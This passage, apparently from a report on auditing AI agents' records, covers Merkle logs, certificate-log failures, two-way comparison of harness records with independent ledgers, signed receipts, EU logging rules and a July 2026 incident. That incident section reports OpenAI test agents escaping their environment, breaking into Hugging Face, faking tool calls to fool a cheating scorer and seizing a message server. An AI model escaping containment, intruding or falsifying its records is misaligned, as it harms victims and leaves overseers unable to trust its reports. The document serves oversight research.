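Losing one entry makes the whole record unprovable, because the proof for every other entry needs a hash computed from the lost one. Keeping a separate copy of the tree's hashes prevents this and takes little space, about 1.1 MB for 17,600 entries.

Anchoring doesn't protect the contents. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that the firm and its auditors need a separate agreement about who stores the events and proofs and who may obtain them.

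Even public logs sometimes keep accepting entries when monitors can't reliably download them. In September 2025, Ayer (2025) reported in *Wyvern 2025h2 and Sphinx 2025h2 get-entries outage* that most attempts to download entries from two DigiCert logs had failed for at least 24 hours. The logs were still accepting certificates and had issued tens of millions of receipts for entries that monitors couldn't see. In *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome*, DeBlasio (2022) announced that Chrome was retiring other logs whose databases had failed beyond recovery.

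People noticed these outages because they download the logs continuously. Cloudflare notes that Chrome requires each part of a log's service to be available at least 99 per cent of the time over 90 days, which allows less than 22 hours of downtime. Nobody downloads a private record every day, so the firm could lose entries in January and not discover the loss until an audit in December. An auditor can shorten that delay by requesting a few random entries each month. The firm could also leave encrypted copies with another organisation and keep the keys, so it can still erase an entry by destroying that entry's key.

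### One flipped bit

A verifiable log can fail even when all its entries survive. Yeti 2022 was a certificate log that DigiCert ran. On 30 June 2021, Cert Spotter calculated the root of its first 65,569,149 entries and got a different value from the one DigiCert had signed. Ayer traced the mismatch to entry 65,562,066. The two leaf hashes that Andrew Ayer posted to the certificate logs' mailing list differ by one bit, the last in the first byte:

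```
hash of the entry:   10110111 00101110 10111101 ...
hash in the tree:    10110110 00101110 10111101 ...
```

DigiCert had computed the root from the wrong hash and signed it. To repair the log, it would have had to find a certificate that matched the wrong hash, which nobody can do, or sign a different root for the same number of entries, which would have looked like tampering. The receipt for the affected certificate could never be verified, and no later root would match the downloaded entries.

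O'Brien (2021) announced in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* that Chrome would retire the log on 21 July. He found no evidence that DigiCert was at fault; hardware faults and even cosmic rays can flip a bit. Website users noticed nothing. Ayer (2021) explains in *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* that browsers require each certificate to carry receipts from several logs, so one log can fail without invalidating the certificate.

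A firm with a single log has no such backup, but a flipped bit would harm it less. If the error were in h5, the firm could still prove the other seven entries, because their proofs use the same faulty hash that went into the root. It couldn't prove r5, and an auditor might suspect the firm of blaming a hardware fault to hide that it had swapped the entry.

An auditor can settle this by applying Ayer's method of finding the error to r5. Ayer flipped each bit of the correct hash in turn until he found a value that was in the tree. If flipping one bit produces the leaf, the entry is almost certainly genuine, because finding a second text whose hash is within one bit of the leaf is nearly as hard as finding a collision. The firm could avoid the problem by having a second machine recalculate the tree from the stored entries before the firm signs each root.

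Careless administration can produce the same cryptographic evidence as fraud. Ayer's list of failures includes an operator who reused a log's signing key for a test log in 2016 and another who connected a test log to a production system's storage in 2020. Both mistakes led to conflicting signed roots, which are the standard proof of a split view. To guard against such mistakes, Sunlight checks each new root against a separately stored copy of the last one before publishing it.

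### Two encodings of one entry

A hash function takes bytes, but software usually handles an entry as a set of named fields. The firm has to convert the fields into bytes before hashing, a step called serialization. JSON, a common text format for this, allows several versions of the same entry:

```
{"to": "supplier", "amount": 10}
{"amount": 10.0, "to": "supplier"}
```

Two versions of a record can have different hashes even if most programs would treat them as equal. If the firm hashes one version and a later software update exports the other, the inclusion proof fails, although nobody has changed the facts. Accented letters cause similar trouble because Unicode can encode many of them in more than one way.

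A dishonest firm could exploit the opposite problem, in which the same bytes have two readings:

```
{"to": "inside address", "to": "outside address"}
```

When a field appears twice, many programs keep the last value and some keep the first. The firm could commit to an entry that lists the address twice and give the auditor software that displays the inside address. The hash would be correct, so the auditor has to reject entries with repeated fields.

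Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid most of these ambiguities by using a deterministic form of CBOR, a binary format, to fix the order of the fields and the encoding of numbers. In their tests, switching from plain JSON to the new fields and format cut the median time per event from 20.3 to 6.0 microseconds, so deterministic encoding doesn't have to slow the log down. Beshane stores entries as JSON but computes the hashes from a separate binary encoding, with the fields in a fixed order and their lengths in a fixed number of bytes. A firm can also keep the exact bytes it hashed, so an auditor never has to recreate them.

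Even specialists can disagree about an encoding. Soon after Valsorda announced Sunlight, Ayer found that at least ten of its logs had signed an all-zero root for an empty tree. The certificate-log standard, which Sunlight was supposed to follow, defines the root of an empty tree as the SHA-256 hash of an empty string. Valsorda traced the difference to a software library written for another log. The fix was simple, but the logs had already signed the wrong root, so any that wanted browsers to accept them had to start again with new keys.

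## What can an independent record show that the root cannot?

Suppose another company runs the server that handles the firm's outgoing email, and logs each delivery. Its log is an independent record, meaning an account of the same events by somebody the firm doesn't control. If the firm leaves an outgoing email out of its own record, its root will still pass every check, but the email will appear in the mail company's log.

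### Comparing two records in both directions

Say that the two records for one day look like this:

```
mail company's log        firm's record             finding
supplier, price list      supplier, price list      match
Fox, customer list        (nothing)                 omitted
(nothing)                 Lopez, safety warning     invented
Khan, contract            Khan, holiday greeting    changed
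```

The auditor looks for each email from the mail company's log in the firm's record, which reveals the ones the firm omitted. It then looks for each email from the firm's record in the log and finds that the warning to Lopez was invented. The altered email to Khan shows up as a mismatch in both searches, because the contract appears in only one record and the greeting only in the other. Both records contain three emails, so an auditor who compared only the totals would have found nothing wrong.

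These findings depend on what the mail company can see. If the agent can also send email by another route, the warning to Lopez may be genuine. If the firm left out an email sent by that other route, neither record would show it. The auditor also has to establish that the agent, not an employee using the same account, sent the email to Fox.

The root is still useful here because, without it, a firm that learned what was in the mail company's log before the audit could add the email to Fox to its own record and claim that the record had been complete all along. An anchored root rules this out, because the firm fixed its version before it knew what the auditor would compare it with.

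### PeerReview

PeerReview, the fault detection system that Haeberlen and colleagues presented in 2007, applied this idea to networks whose computers belong to different organisations. Each computer keeps a secure log of the messages it sends and receives, so a message between two computers should appear in both logs. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel had described the problem in *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection* as a "he-said-she-said" dispute, in which two computers accuse each other of failing and nobody else can tell which is right.

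PeerReview also guarantees that a computer following the rules can defend itself against a false accusation. The firm would want the same protection, since the mail company could invent an email to Fox. If the firm's system signed every outgoing message, the mail company would need a valid signature to back up its log.

In PeerReview, other computers, called witnesses, inspect each log. They read its entries, unlike the witnesses that countersign checkpoints. According to an attendee's notes on the conference talk, Haeberlen and colleagues had witnesses check the logs only with some probability, because the overhead would otherwise grow with the square of the number of computers. They assigned witnesses by a calculation called consistent hashing to make collusion harder. They tried the system on a network filesystem, a peer-to-peer system and a multicast system.

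In PeerReview, every computer in the network runs the logging software. An AI agent interacts with databases, websites and mail servers that don't run such software, so someone has to add the second record.

### A ledger outside the agent's software

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested two-way comparison on AI agents that write software. Such an agent is run by a harness, a program that sends the model its instructions, carries out the model's tool calls, and writes the record of the run. The study used five harnesses (aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent) and fourteen programming tasks of up to seven minutes each. Eight tasks recreated failures from software in use, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems. The researchers repeated the experiment with models from three companies.

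A harness has to call the model, and it has to act on the computer it runs on. The researchers put a recorder at each of these points:

- On the model side, a proxy logs every request the harness sends and every reply it receives.
- On the computer's side, a monitor logs every process that starts, the code it returns when it ends, and every file that changes.

Both write to a ledger outside the harness. Each row contains the hash of the previous row, and a public service timestamps the latest row. Another small program copies the harness's own record as the harness writes it, so comparing the copy with the record directly reveals any later edit.

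To compare the accounts, software splits the harness's record into units, such as one message from the model or the output of one tool. It checks whether each unit appears in the ledger, then whether each unit of the ledger appears in the record. Every record format needs its own splitting rule of 15 to 26 lines of code, and some formats need exemptions for text that a harness legitimately adds.

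In the first test, the researchers made aider falsify its record while it was running. In 14 runs it left out the model's first reply, and in another 14 it added a paragraph the model had never written, saying that every test had passed. The harness's own hash chain verified on all 28 runs because it covered the false text, but comparing the record with the ledger exposed the falsification every time.

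That was the easiest test, because the researchers knew in advance what was false. They then had a script alter copies of records they hadn't used to write the splitting rules. Later, they repeated the test with every rule and exemption fixed before the runs began.

| Test | Omissions found | Inventions found | Rewrites found | Total | False alarms on unaltered records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
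| Record falsified during the run | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 | Not tested | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Held-out records, five harnesses | 43 of 44 | 38 of 43 | 28 of 28 | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 of 115 with later exemptions |
| Rules fixed first, three harnesses | 29 of 30 | 19 of 19 | 16 of 17 | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Same rules, the other two harnesses | 21 of 21 | 21 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

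At the rate that produced these 37 false alarms, an auditor would wrongly accuse about a third of honest record keepers. Most of the alarms had one harmless cause. The last tool output of a run stays in the record, but the harness never sends it back to the model, so it never passes through the proxy. The researchers had exempted this output in advance for one format, and they extended the exemption to two others after reading the records. With all the exemptions in place, one false alarm remained, but a rule written to fit the records it is tested on will naturally do well on them.

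The later tests are better evidence. The researchers fixed the rules first, and the comparison then raised no false alarms on 140 unaltered records across all five harnesses. To check that the rules weren't too lenient, they also compared 199 unaltered records with ledgers from the wrong runs, and the software flagged every one. If the true false-alarm rate were 2 per cent, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none in 140 records, and the runs repeat the same fourteen tasks. The count of 52 also depends on a later correction, because the researchers' original scoring script couldn't read opencode's exported database properly and credited only three of its eight omissions.

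An auditor would have to write new rules for each new record format, and should expect something like the 37 false alarms while revising them. An adversary that knew the rules tried to get false entries past the comparison and found one gap, which the researchers then closed.

### When the model hears the same lie

The model's record contains whatever the harness sent to the model. If the harness reports a failed test to the model as passed and writes the same result in its own record, the two records match.

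Dai and colleagues tried this on 14 runs. Eleven of them had a failing result to falsify, and in all 11 the monitor on the computer's side had logged the test process's exit code, which showed the failure. The monitor raised no false alarms on 14 ordinary runs.

For the firm's email, a log of the model's traffic would show a request from the model to send a message to an outside address, but not whether the message was sent. Confirming that takes a record from the place where the action happened, such as the mail company's log.

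An independent record can still be incomplete. In the test on three harnesses, with the rules fixed beforehand, two alterations were missed. One of them changed "failed" to "passed" in the final tool output of a run. That output never reached the proxy, and the monitor had recorded the process's return code but not its text.

### What readers missed

An auditor might hope to spot a false record by reading it closely. Dai and colleagues gave records to three AI models from different companies and to a human panel. The readers were good at diagnosing the software faults. The best model named the fault in 91 per cent of the original runs, using the harness's record, the failing test's output and the final code changes.

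The models were much worse at noticing changes to the record. The best model noticed half of the alterations, and the two models that named faults most often couldn't tell what a harness had left out. The human panel noticed 42 of 115 alterations, including 16 of 46 omissions, and wrongly suspected 11 of 115 genuine records.

The models also claimed independent support for more of their evidence than the researchers' labels justified, by 18 to 55 percentage points. When aider added its invented paragraph about the tests, the best model cited that paragraph in all 14 of its answers, although it labeled the text as the agent's own account.

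Giving the models the ledger as extra reading hardly helped. For the same model, the share of evidence with independent support rose by 5.3 points on one set of runs and fell by 1.4 points on another. Much of what the models cited from the ledger was the agent's own words. The ledger can show that the agent wrote "every test passes", but the tests may still have failed. An auditor with two records should therefore use software to compare them before anyone reads them.

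### Omissions nobody planned

The comparison also revealed faults that the researchers hadn't introduced. The third company's model sent SWE-agent 412 tool calls, and 37 of them were missing from the saved record. The gaps affected 19 of 28 runs. In 21 cases the model had made several calls at once, which SWE-agent doesn't accept, and in 14 it had used an option that SWE-agent rejects. Dai and colleagues couldn't explain the other two. SWE-agent reported the rejections to the model but recorded neither the calls nor the rejections.

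Nobody was hiding anything, and SWE-agent didn't carry out the calls it rejected, but an auditor may still want to know what an agent tried to do. If the firm's agent tried to send customer data to two outside addresses at once and the harness refused, a record kept this way would not show the attempt. Of the 395 unaltered records from all the experiments, 33 contained a gap or a mislabelled entry that could mislead a reader.

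The researchers also searched the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, for a tamper-evident record that an outsider could check against something the framework hadn't written. None had one. Three kept an append-only audit log, which is only as trustworthy as the software that writes it. On a separate measure, fourteen either kept no lasting record of a session or rewrote or deleted the record in normal use.

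AI models scored each framework in three separate passes. A model from a second company also found no framework with such a record, but the human reviewers checked only other parts of the audit. The sample excludes products without public source code, such as Claude Code, and four of the sixteen projects were nearly dormant. A firm can also add its own recorder around any of these frameworks, so the audit's findings about the products may not hold for every firm that uses them.

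### Who could keep the second record?

Dai and colleagues assumed that the harness might produce false output but that the party running the computer was honest. In a company audit, the firm runs the computer and could edit the ledger as easily as the record, so the auditor needs a ledger that somebody else controls.

| Source | What it can record | What the auditor has to assume | What it can miss |
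|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests to the model and its replies | The provider is honest, keeps copies and will release them | Calls to other models, and whether an action took place |
| Gateway | Messages that pass through it | The firm controls neither the gateway nor its signing key | Messages that take another route |
| Receipts from services | The calls each service received | The services are honest and choose to issue receipts | Services that don't take part, and actions inside the firm |
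| Recorder on the owner's machine | What agents report, or what a system monitor observes | The machine's administrator is honest | False reports, and actions on other machines |
| Attested hardware | Whatever reaches the recorder | The chip is secure and the recording program is sound | Anything that never reaches the recorder |

#### The model provider

A firm that rents its model from a provider already sends that provider every request. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs on the first three harnesses. Each copy matched the ledger byte for byte, and comparing the records with the copies gave the same findings as comparing them with the ledger. An auditor could use such copies to catch a firm that had edited its own ledger.

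Coverage was poorer for cline and opencode, which receive the model's replies as a stream. The provider returned copies of 192 of cline's 268 calls and 234 of opencode's 316. The researchers fetched the copies for the 84 runs within 24 hours, but an auditor who arrives months later may find that the provider has deleted them. The auditor should also get the copies directly from the provider, because a firm that passes them on can leave some out.

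This source doesn't exist if the firm runs an open model on its own machines. It also doesn't help when an AI company is audited for what its own agents did, because that company is the model provider.

#### Gateways

A gateway sits between the agent and its tools and records what passes between them. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, surveyed several such products and asked who holds the key that signs the log. Pipelock runs beside the agent as a separate process. AgentROA, a proposed internet standard, places the signer where traffic leaves the network of the operator, the party that runs the agent. Attested Intelligence sells a proxy that signs a receipt for every tool call. The operator controls the signer in all three.

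That arrangement can catch an agent that misreports its own actions, but it doesn't bind the firm. Pipelock's developers list independent third-party signing as a future feature. Signet, another project, lets the server that provides a tool sign its responses with its own key. The signature is independent evidence if a supplier runs the server, but not if the server is the firm's own customer database.

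A gateway also has to be the only way out of the network. In the 84 runs, Dai and colleagues confined each harness to a network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no connection that bypassed the proxy succeeded. A firm could confine its agents the same way, but the auditor would need evidence that it had done so on every machine for the whole audit period.

#### Receipts from the services an agent calls

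Figuera proposes that each outside service should sign a receipt for what the agent asked it to do. The protocol, called Sello, works as follows:

1. The agent shows the service a signed access token that contains its owner's public encryption key. The agent can't swap in a different key without breaking the signature.
2. The service handles the request and writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time.
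3. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with its own key, and submits it to a public Merkle log that witnesses check.
4. The owner searches the log for a hash of the token, checks the proofs and signatures, and decrypts the receipts.

Neither the agent nor its operator can forge a receipt, because neither holds a service's signing key. The receipts also add little overhead. In tests on a laptop with a simulated log, each was 467 bytes and took about 0.45 milliseconds to make and 0.28 to check.

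The design protects an owner, such as a customer who uses an agent that the firm hosts, from whoever runs the agent. If the firm is also the owner, it holds the decryption key and can refuse to show the auditor what the receipts contain. An auditor who knows the token can still count the receipts, because the token's hash is in the unencrypted part of each one, and could ask the firm to decrypt them all. Figuera suggests encrypting each receipt to a regulator as well as to the owner, but hasn't built this.

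The count might still be wrong, because a log's operator could return ten receipts when there are twenty, and all ten would pass every check. An auditor can guard against this by downloading the whole log, or by searching several logs if the service submitted the receipt to more than one. Receipts contain hashes instead of the original text, so a receipt for an email that the firm omitted would prove that something happened, but not what. The auditor would have to ask the service for its copy of the email.

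An agent that calls no participating service leaves no receipts, so the owner can't distinguish it from an agent that did nothing. Figuera sketches a partial remedy in which certain services issue receipts at regular intervals whether or not the agent calls them, so that a missing receipt is suspicious. That wouldn't help with file reads and database queries inside the firm, which produce no independent receipts.

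The larger obstacle is that services have little reason to take part. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. Unlike exchange customers checking their own balances, a service gains nothing by documenting what somebody else's agent did. The paper suggests this might change if the law required receipts, if payment systems settled only when there was a receipt, or if customers would pay more for services that issue them.

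#### A recorder on the owner's machine

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) argues that people are entitled to a complete record of what AI agents do on their own computers, and introduces a recorder called PunkGo to provide it. The paper calls PunkGo a kernel, the usual name for the core of an operating system, but it runs as an ordinary process. When an agent submits an action, PunkGo checks that the agent has permission and enough budget left, adds the action to a Merkle tree, and returns a receipt. In tests it handled about 400 actions a second, which is plenty for one person's agents.

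An agent runs a command without PunkGo watching, then submits hashes of the input and output. PunkGo checks the format of the submission but not whether the command produced that output. If the agent reported an inside address for r5, PunkGo would record the inside address. PunkGo's log would then match the agent's own record, because both came from the agent.

Zhang's argument that the log is complete covers only actions that agents submit and that PunkGo accepts. In a test of 20 actions, PunkGo recorded the 15 permitted ones but not the five that broke the rules. Zhang describes this as a deliberate choice and says that PunkGo could log refusals too. As it stands, an auditor couldn't use the log to look for attempts to break the rules.

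A monitor inside the operating system could check the agents' reports. Linux has a facility called eBPF that lets small programs monitor the requests that other software makes to the system. Zhang proposes comparing those observations with the actions that agents declare, but the two are hard to match. The monitor records programs starting and files opening, and somebody has to work out which of these events make up an action such as "the agent edited this document for this task". Zhang regards that as a separate research problem.

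Anyone with administrator access can stop PunkGo, change its database and rebuild the tree. This may be acceptable on a personal computer, where the administrator is the person who wants to monitor the agent, but in an audit of a firm, the administrator works for the firm being audited.

#### Attested hardware

Some processors, such as those with Intel's SGX or TDX, can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't alter. They can also sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program running there. Zhang proposes, as future work, running PunkGo in such an area and anchoring its roots elsewhere.

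The auditor would then know that the firm hadn't modified the recorder, provided the chip's protection holds and its maker is honest. An attested recorder can still receive false reports, and the firm can run another copy of the agent on a machine without a recorder. Attestation is therefore more useful for a recorder that observes actions directly, such as a gateway that all outgoing email must pass through.

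### Collusion and missing routes

If the mail company agrees to delete the line about Fox, neither record will contain the email. Every independent record is vulnerable to this kind of collusion, and the remedies make it harder but don't rule it out. For example, if the mail company anchored its own log, it could help the firm only by leaving the email out before the next checkpoint, not after an investigation had begun.

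More sources also help. If the mail company, the model provider and the recipient all have some trace of the email, the firm needs all three to cooperate to hide it. Figuera similarly argues that a false receipt stands out if the real action would have involved other services and none of them has a matching receipt. But for many actions, at most one outsider could know.

PeerReview assigned witnesses by calculation so that a computer couldn't choose witnesses that would favor it. But a firm chooses its own mail company and model provider, and both want to keep it as a customer. An auditor might reasonably give more weight to a record from a party that would lose something by lying, such as a bank that has to account for every payment.

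The firm can also bypass the records without anyone's help, by opening an account with a second model provider or letting the agent send messages through a service that nobody monitors. Comparing records won't reveal this unless the hidden activity leaves a trace in one of them. The auditor can ask for a list of all the firm's accounts and network exits and check it against invoices, but the invoices won't include an account that somebody pays for privately.

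### The privacy cost of a second log

A ledger of everything passed between the agent and its model contains the same customer data and internal messages that the firm wanted to keep from the auditor. In the 84 runs, the ledger had to hold 1.08 times as much data as the records it checked, and it took up 2.78 times as much space in the format Dai and colleagues used. The proxy added only about a millisecond to each call, so speed was less of a concern.

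The second copy gives intruders another target and gives courts another place to send an order. If a customer asks the firm to delete their data, the request also has to reach whoever keeps the ledger. Sello avoids much of this by putting only hashes in its receipts and encrypting them. Its public log still shows which service signed each receipt and which token the agent used, so anyone can see how often each agent calls each service.

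The firm and the outside recorder could also compare their records without showing the auditor every message. They would agree on a secret salt, hash each message with it, and give the auditor only the hashes. The firm would include its hashes in the leaves of its tree so the root covers them. The auditor could then see which messages one side lacks and ask to read only those.

This works only if both sides hash the same bytes, and real harnesses make that difficult. In some runs, cline cut long tool outputs to 8,000 characters before sending them to the model but kept the full text in its record. The two hashes wouldn't match, and the auditor would have to open both versions to find that nothing was wrong.

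## What do current rules and tools give an auditor of AI agents?

A firm could anchor its agent's record and have its mail company keep a second record, but many firms will do neither unless a law, a standard or a customer requires it. An auditor would want to know whether such a rule requires tamper evidence, a root that someone outside the firm holds, and a record that the firm doesn't write.

### The EU's logging requirement

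Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of ..." throughout their lifetime. The Act treats software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so an agent that decides on loan applications would need such logs. The firm's agent writes to suppliers, so it probably wouldn't need them.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, companies that supply or use high-risk systems must also keep the logs they control for at least six months, and public authorities can request them. These provisions don't give an insurer or a customer the same right.

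The logging requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union amended the Act to delay it, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 12, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

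Even when it applies, Article 12 won't require any of the three things an auditor would want. Sahu (2026), in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, notes that the Act doesn't prescribe a record format with integrity properties, but argues that a format only its author can check wouldn't satisfy the Act. The wording quoted above contains no such condition, so a plain text file that the firm's administrators can edit would seem to be enough.

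Technical standards may supply some of the detail. The European draft on logging is prEN 18229-1, published as CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). In May 2026 the drafting committee sent it to national standards bodies for comment, so its requirements could still change. The abstract on StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page lists terminology, requirements and guidance for organisations that sell AI systems or put them into service, but doesn't mention tamper evidence, although the final requirements might.

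ISO/IEC 24970 sets out an information model for AI logs but, according to Sahu, doesn't prescribe a format with integrity properties.

### Internet drafts and one published standard

Sahu's document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal submitted to the IETF, the body that sets many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit one, and it expires after six months unless someone renews it. A draft gains standing if an IETF working group adopts it, and more if the IETF publishes it as an RFC.

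Sahu compares the proposal with seven other drafts for recording what agents do. All seven have an author's surname in their file names, which marks them as individual proposals rather than working group drafts, whose names begin with "draft-ietf". Mih's draft on checkpointed logs is also an individual proposal.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) defines eleven mandatory fields, including the agent's identity, the type of action, its outcome and the hash of the previous record. Signatures are optional, and a firm could rebuild the whole chain in private. Each session starts a new chain, so the firm could also delete an entire session without breaking a link.

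Sharif's format records a tool call's parameters only as an unsalted SHA-256 hash, so someone could recover a short command by hashing guesses and comparing the results. The draft, which was due to expire on 29 September 2026, still gives August 2026 as the start of the EU's logging requirement.

Sahu's format requires a signature on every record. Each link is a hash of the previous line's exact bytes, which avoids disputes over JSON formatting. An auditor can check the log offline with the signer's public key.

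Sahu leaves anchoring optional because some intended users work on networks that can't reach an outside service. The draft acknowledges that, without an anchor, nobody can detect the removal of the latest records, and it warns against claiming that such a log records everything the agent did. Commercial software for macOS already uses the format.

The most established of these efforts is SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), whose architecture the IETF has published as RFC 9943. A firm signs a statement and registers it with a transparency service, which returns a receipt. Several of the individual drafts apply SCITT to agents. A firm using Sahu's format could register the latest value of its chain the same way.

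| Rule or format | Standing | Tamper evidence | Root held outside the firm | Record the firm doesn't write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 of the AI Act | Law, applying from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| prEN 18229-1 | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026 | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| Sharif | One author's proposal | Hash chain | Not required | Not required |
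| Sahu | One author's proposal | Hash chain and signatures | Optional | Not required |
| Mih | One author's proposal | Signed checkpoints | Needed before a log counts as witnessed | Not required |
| SCITT | Published by the IETF | Signed statements and receipts | Yes, if another organisation runs the service | Not required |

A firm could therefore adopt any of the four formats in the table and still leave r5 out of its record.

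### What monitoring tools leave out

Many firms already use observability tools, which log prompts, tool calls and errors so that engineers can find faults. *Auditable Agents* argues that an auditor needs answers to five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. The paper draws on an earlier survey of 17 observability tools and concludes that such tools don't address responsibility or the integrity of evidence.

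Logs tend to leave out retries, approvals and handoffs between agents. Suppose a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent rewords it and gets a manager's approval. If the log contains only the email that went out, the auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the policy from the start or found a way around it.

The framework's integrity scale has four levels: no protection, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Only two of the approaches that the researchers surveyed offered tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. But the highest level is lenient, because a firm can reach it by signing its own log, even if nobody outside the firm holds a root.

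The researchers also respond to the objection that auditable logging adds too much overhead. They cite Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. The same group built Aegis and has not yet demonstrated a complete audit of a deployed system. Still, the group's conclusion about integrity is consistent with Dai and colleagues' audit of sixteen agent frameworks.

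### What the Hugging Face investigators received

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face led to an unusually detailed public account of the records available to investigators. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws when the agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions but says that the company didn't know which model was behind them. According to a later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face compiled the log by recovering some of the attacking agents' own logs from an outside server they had used and matching them with logs from its own platform. The total of about 17,600 covers only the actions it could recover, and it deciphered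 most, but not all, of the encrypted material.

The two companies then connected their investigations by comparing records, and each held evidence that the other hadn't written. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

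OpenAI also brought in METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their two main sources, which are in the last two rows of this table.

| Record | Who wrote it | Who selected it |
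|---|---|---|
| Platform logs | Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face |
| About 17,600 actions | The agents, on an outside server | Hugging Face, from what it could recover |
| More than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged | The agents, on a server that OpenAI ran | OpenAI supplied the entries with the prefix that the agents used for messages |
| About 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning | OpenAI's systems | OpenAI, by keyword searches |

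OpenAI first selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. This search could miss agents that had helped in other ways. After the researchers reported gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. Some of these were also in the first set.

The researchers couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data, and OpenAI provided it several times. They also couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down.

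OpenAI attested that the transcripts it shared were unredacted, and the researchers saw no sign of redaction. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI let them quote only 30 verbatim in the public version. OpenAI also removed some figures and details of how it had trained and used the main model. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where their report notes it.

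The scope was a larger restriction. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, which left out earlier incidents in training, how the agents later broke into OpenAI's own systems, and whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective. The researchers also didn't check the claims in OpenAI's report, which they hadn't seen before publication. OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings.

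### Could the investigators tell whether the records were complete?

Wijk and colleagues could partly test the transcripts because they also had the messages. They chose 100 messages at random and looked for the action that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the message board. The transcripts captured a little over 90 per cent of it, because many had pieces missing.

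This test compared two records using a small sample, which works well for finding large gaps. But about 1,200 agents had used the board. If they had all written equally often, a sample of 100 messages would fail to reveal one agent with a missing transcript about 92 per cent of the time. And because both records came from OpenAI, the test couldn't detect an agent whose messages and transcript were both missing.

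Hugging Face's records are a more independent test of the transcripts. The transcripts matched Hugging Face's account of when the agents lost access to its systems. Comparing each of the 17,600 actions it recovered with the transcripts would be a much stronger test.

The agents had also tried to falsify the evidence. Many believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. The researchers found that at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained faked tool calls, which showed one command when a different one had run. All of these were small tests and easy to spot, but the researchers acknowledged that they might have missed subtler fakes.

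The researchers saw no agent succeed in deleting or editing an old message, and thought it unlikely that this had affected their data. But they couldn't rule it out, because agents had gained administrator access to the message server by 19 July and OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July. If an outside party had held a root of the messages from 13 July, the researchers could have checked whether those messages had changed in the following week. A root wouldn't have exposed the faked tool calls, which were false when the transcripts first recorded them.

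The transcripts also lacked a time for each action, so the researchers estimated the times. They checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls.

Even with this much access, Wijk and colleagues could read only a small part of the material themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments). They gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and used roughly $400,000 in free computing credit from OpenAI. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers couldn't rule out that the model had misled them on purpose.

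### Who can demand the records?

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood saw the transcripts because OpenAI asked them to carry out the analysis. This kind of access depends on the company's goodwill. Wijk and colleagues say they were aware that their work might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their findings.

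Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty begins only when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI had never released the main model in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available and accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents involved, so the duty might still cover part of the incident. But the company writes the incident report, and the regulator may not have seen the logs behind it.

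Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to require companies to publish agent traces, including what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. That would give outsiders much more to examine, but the company would still write the traces.

### Are simple internal logs enough?

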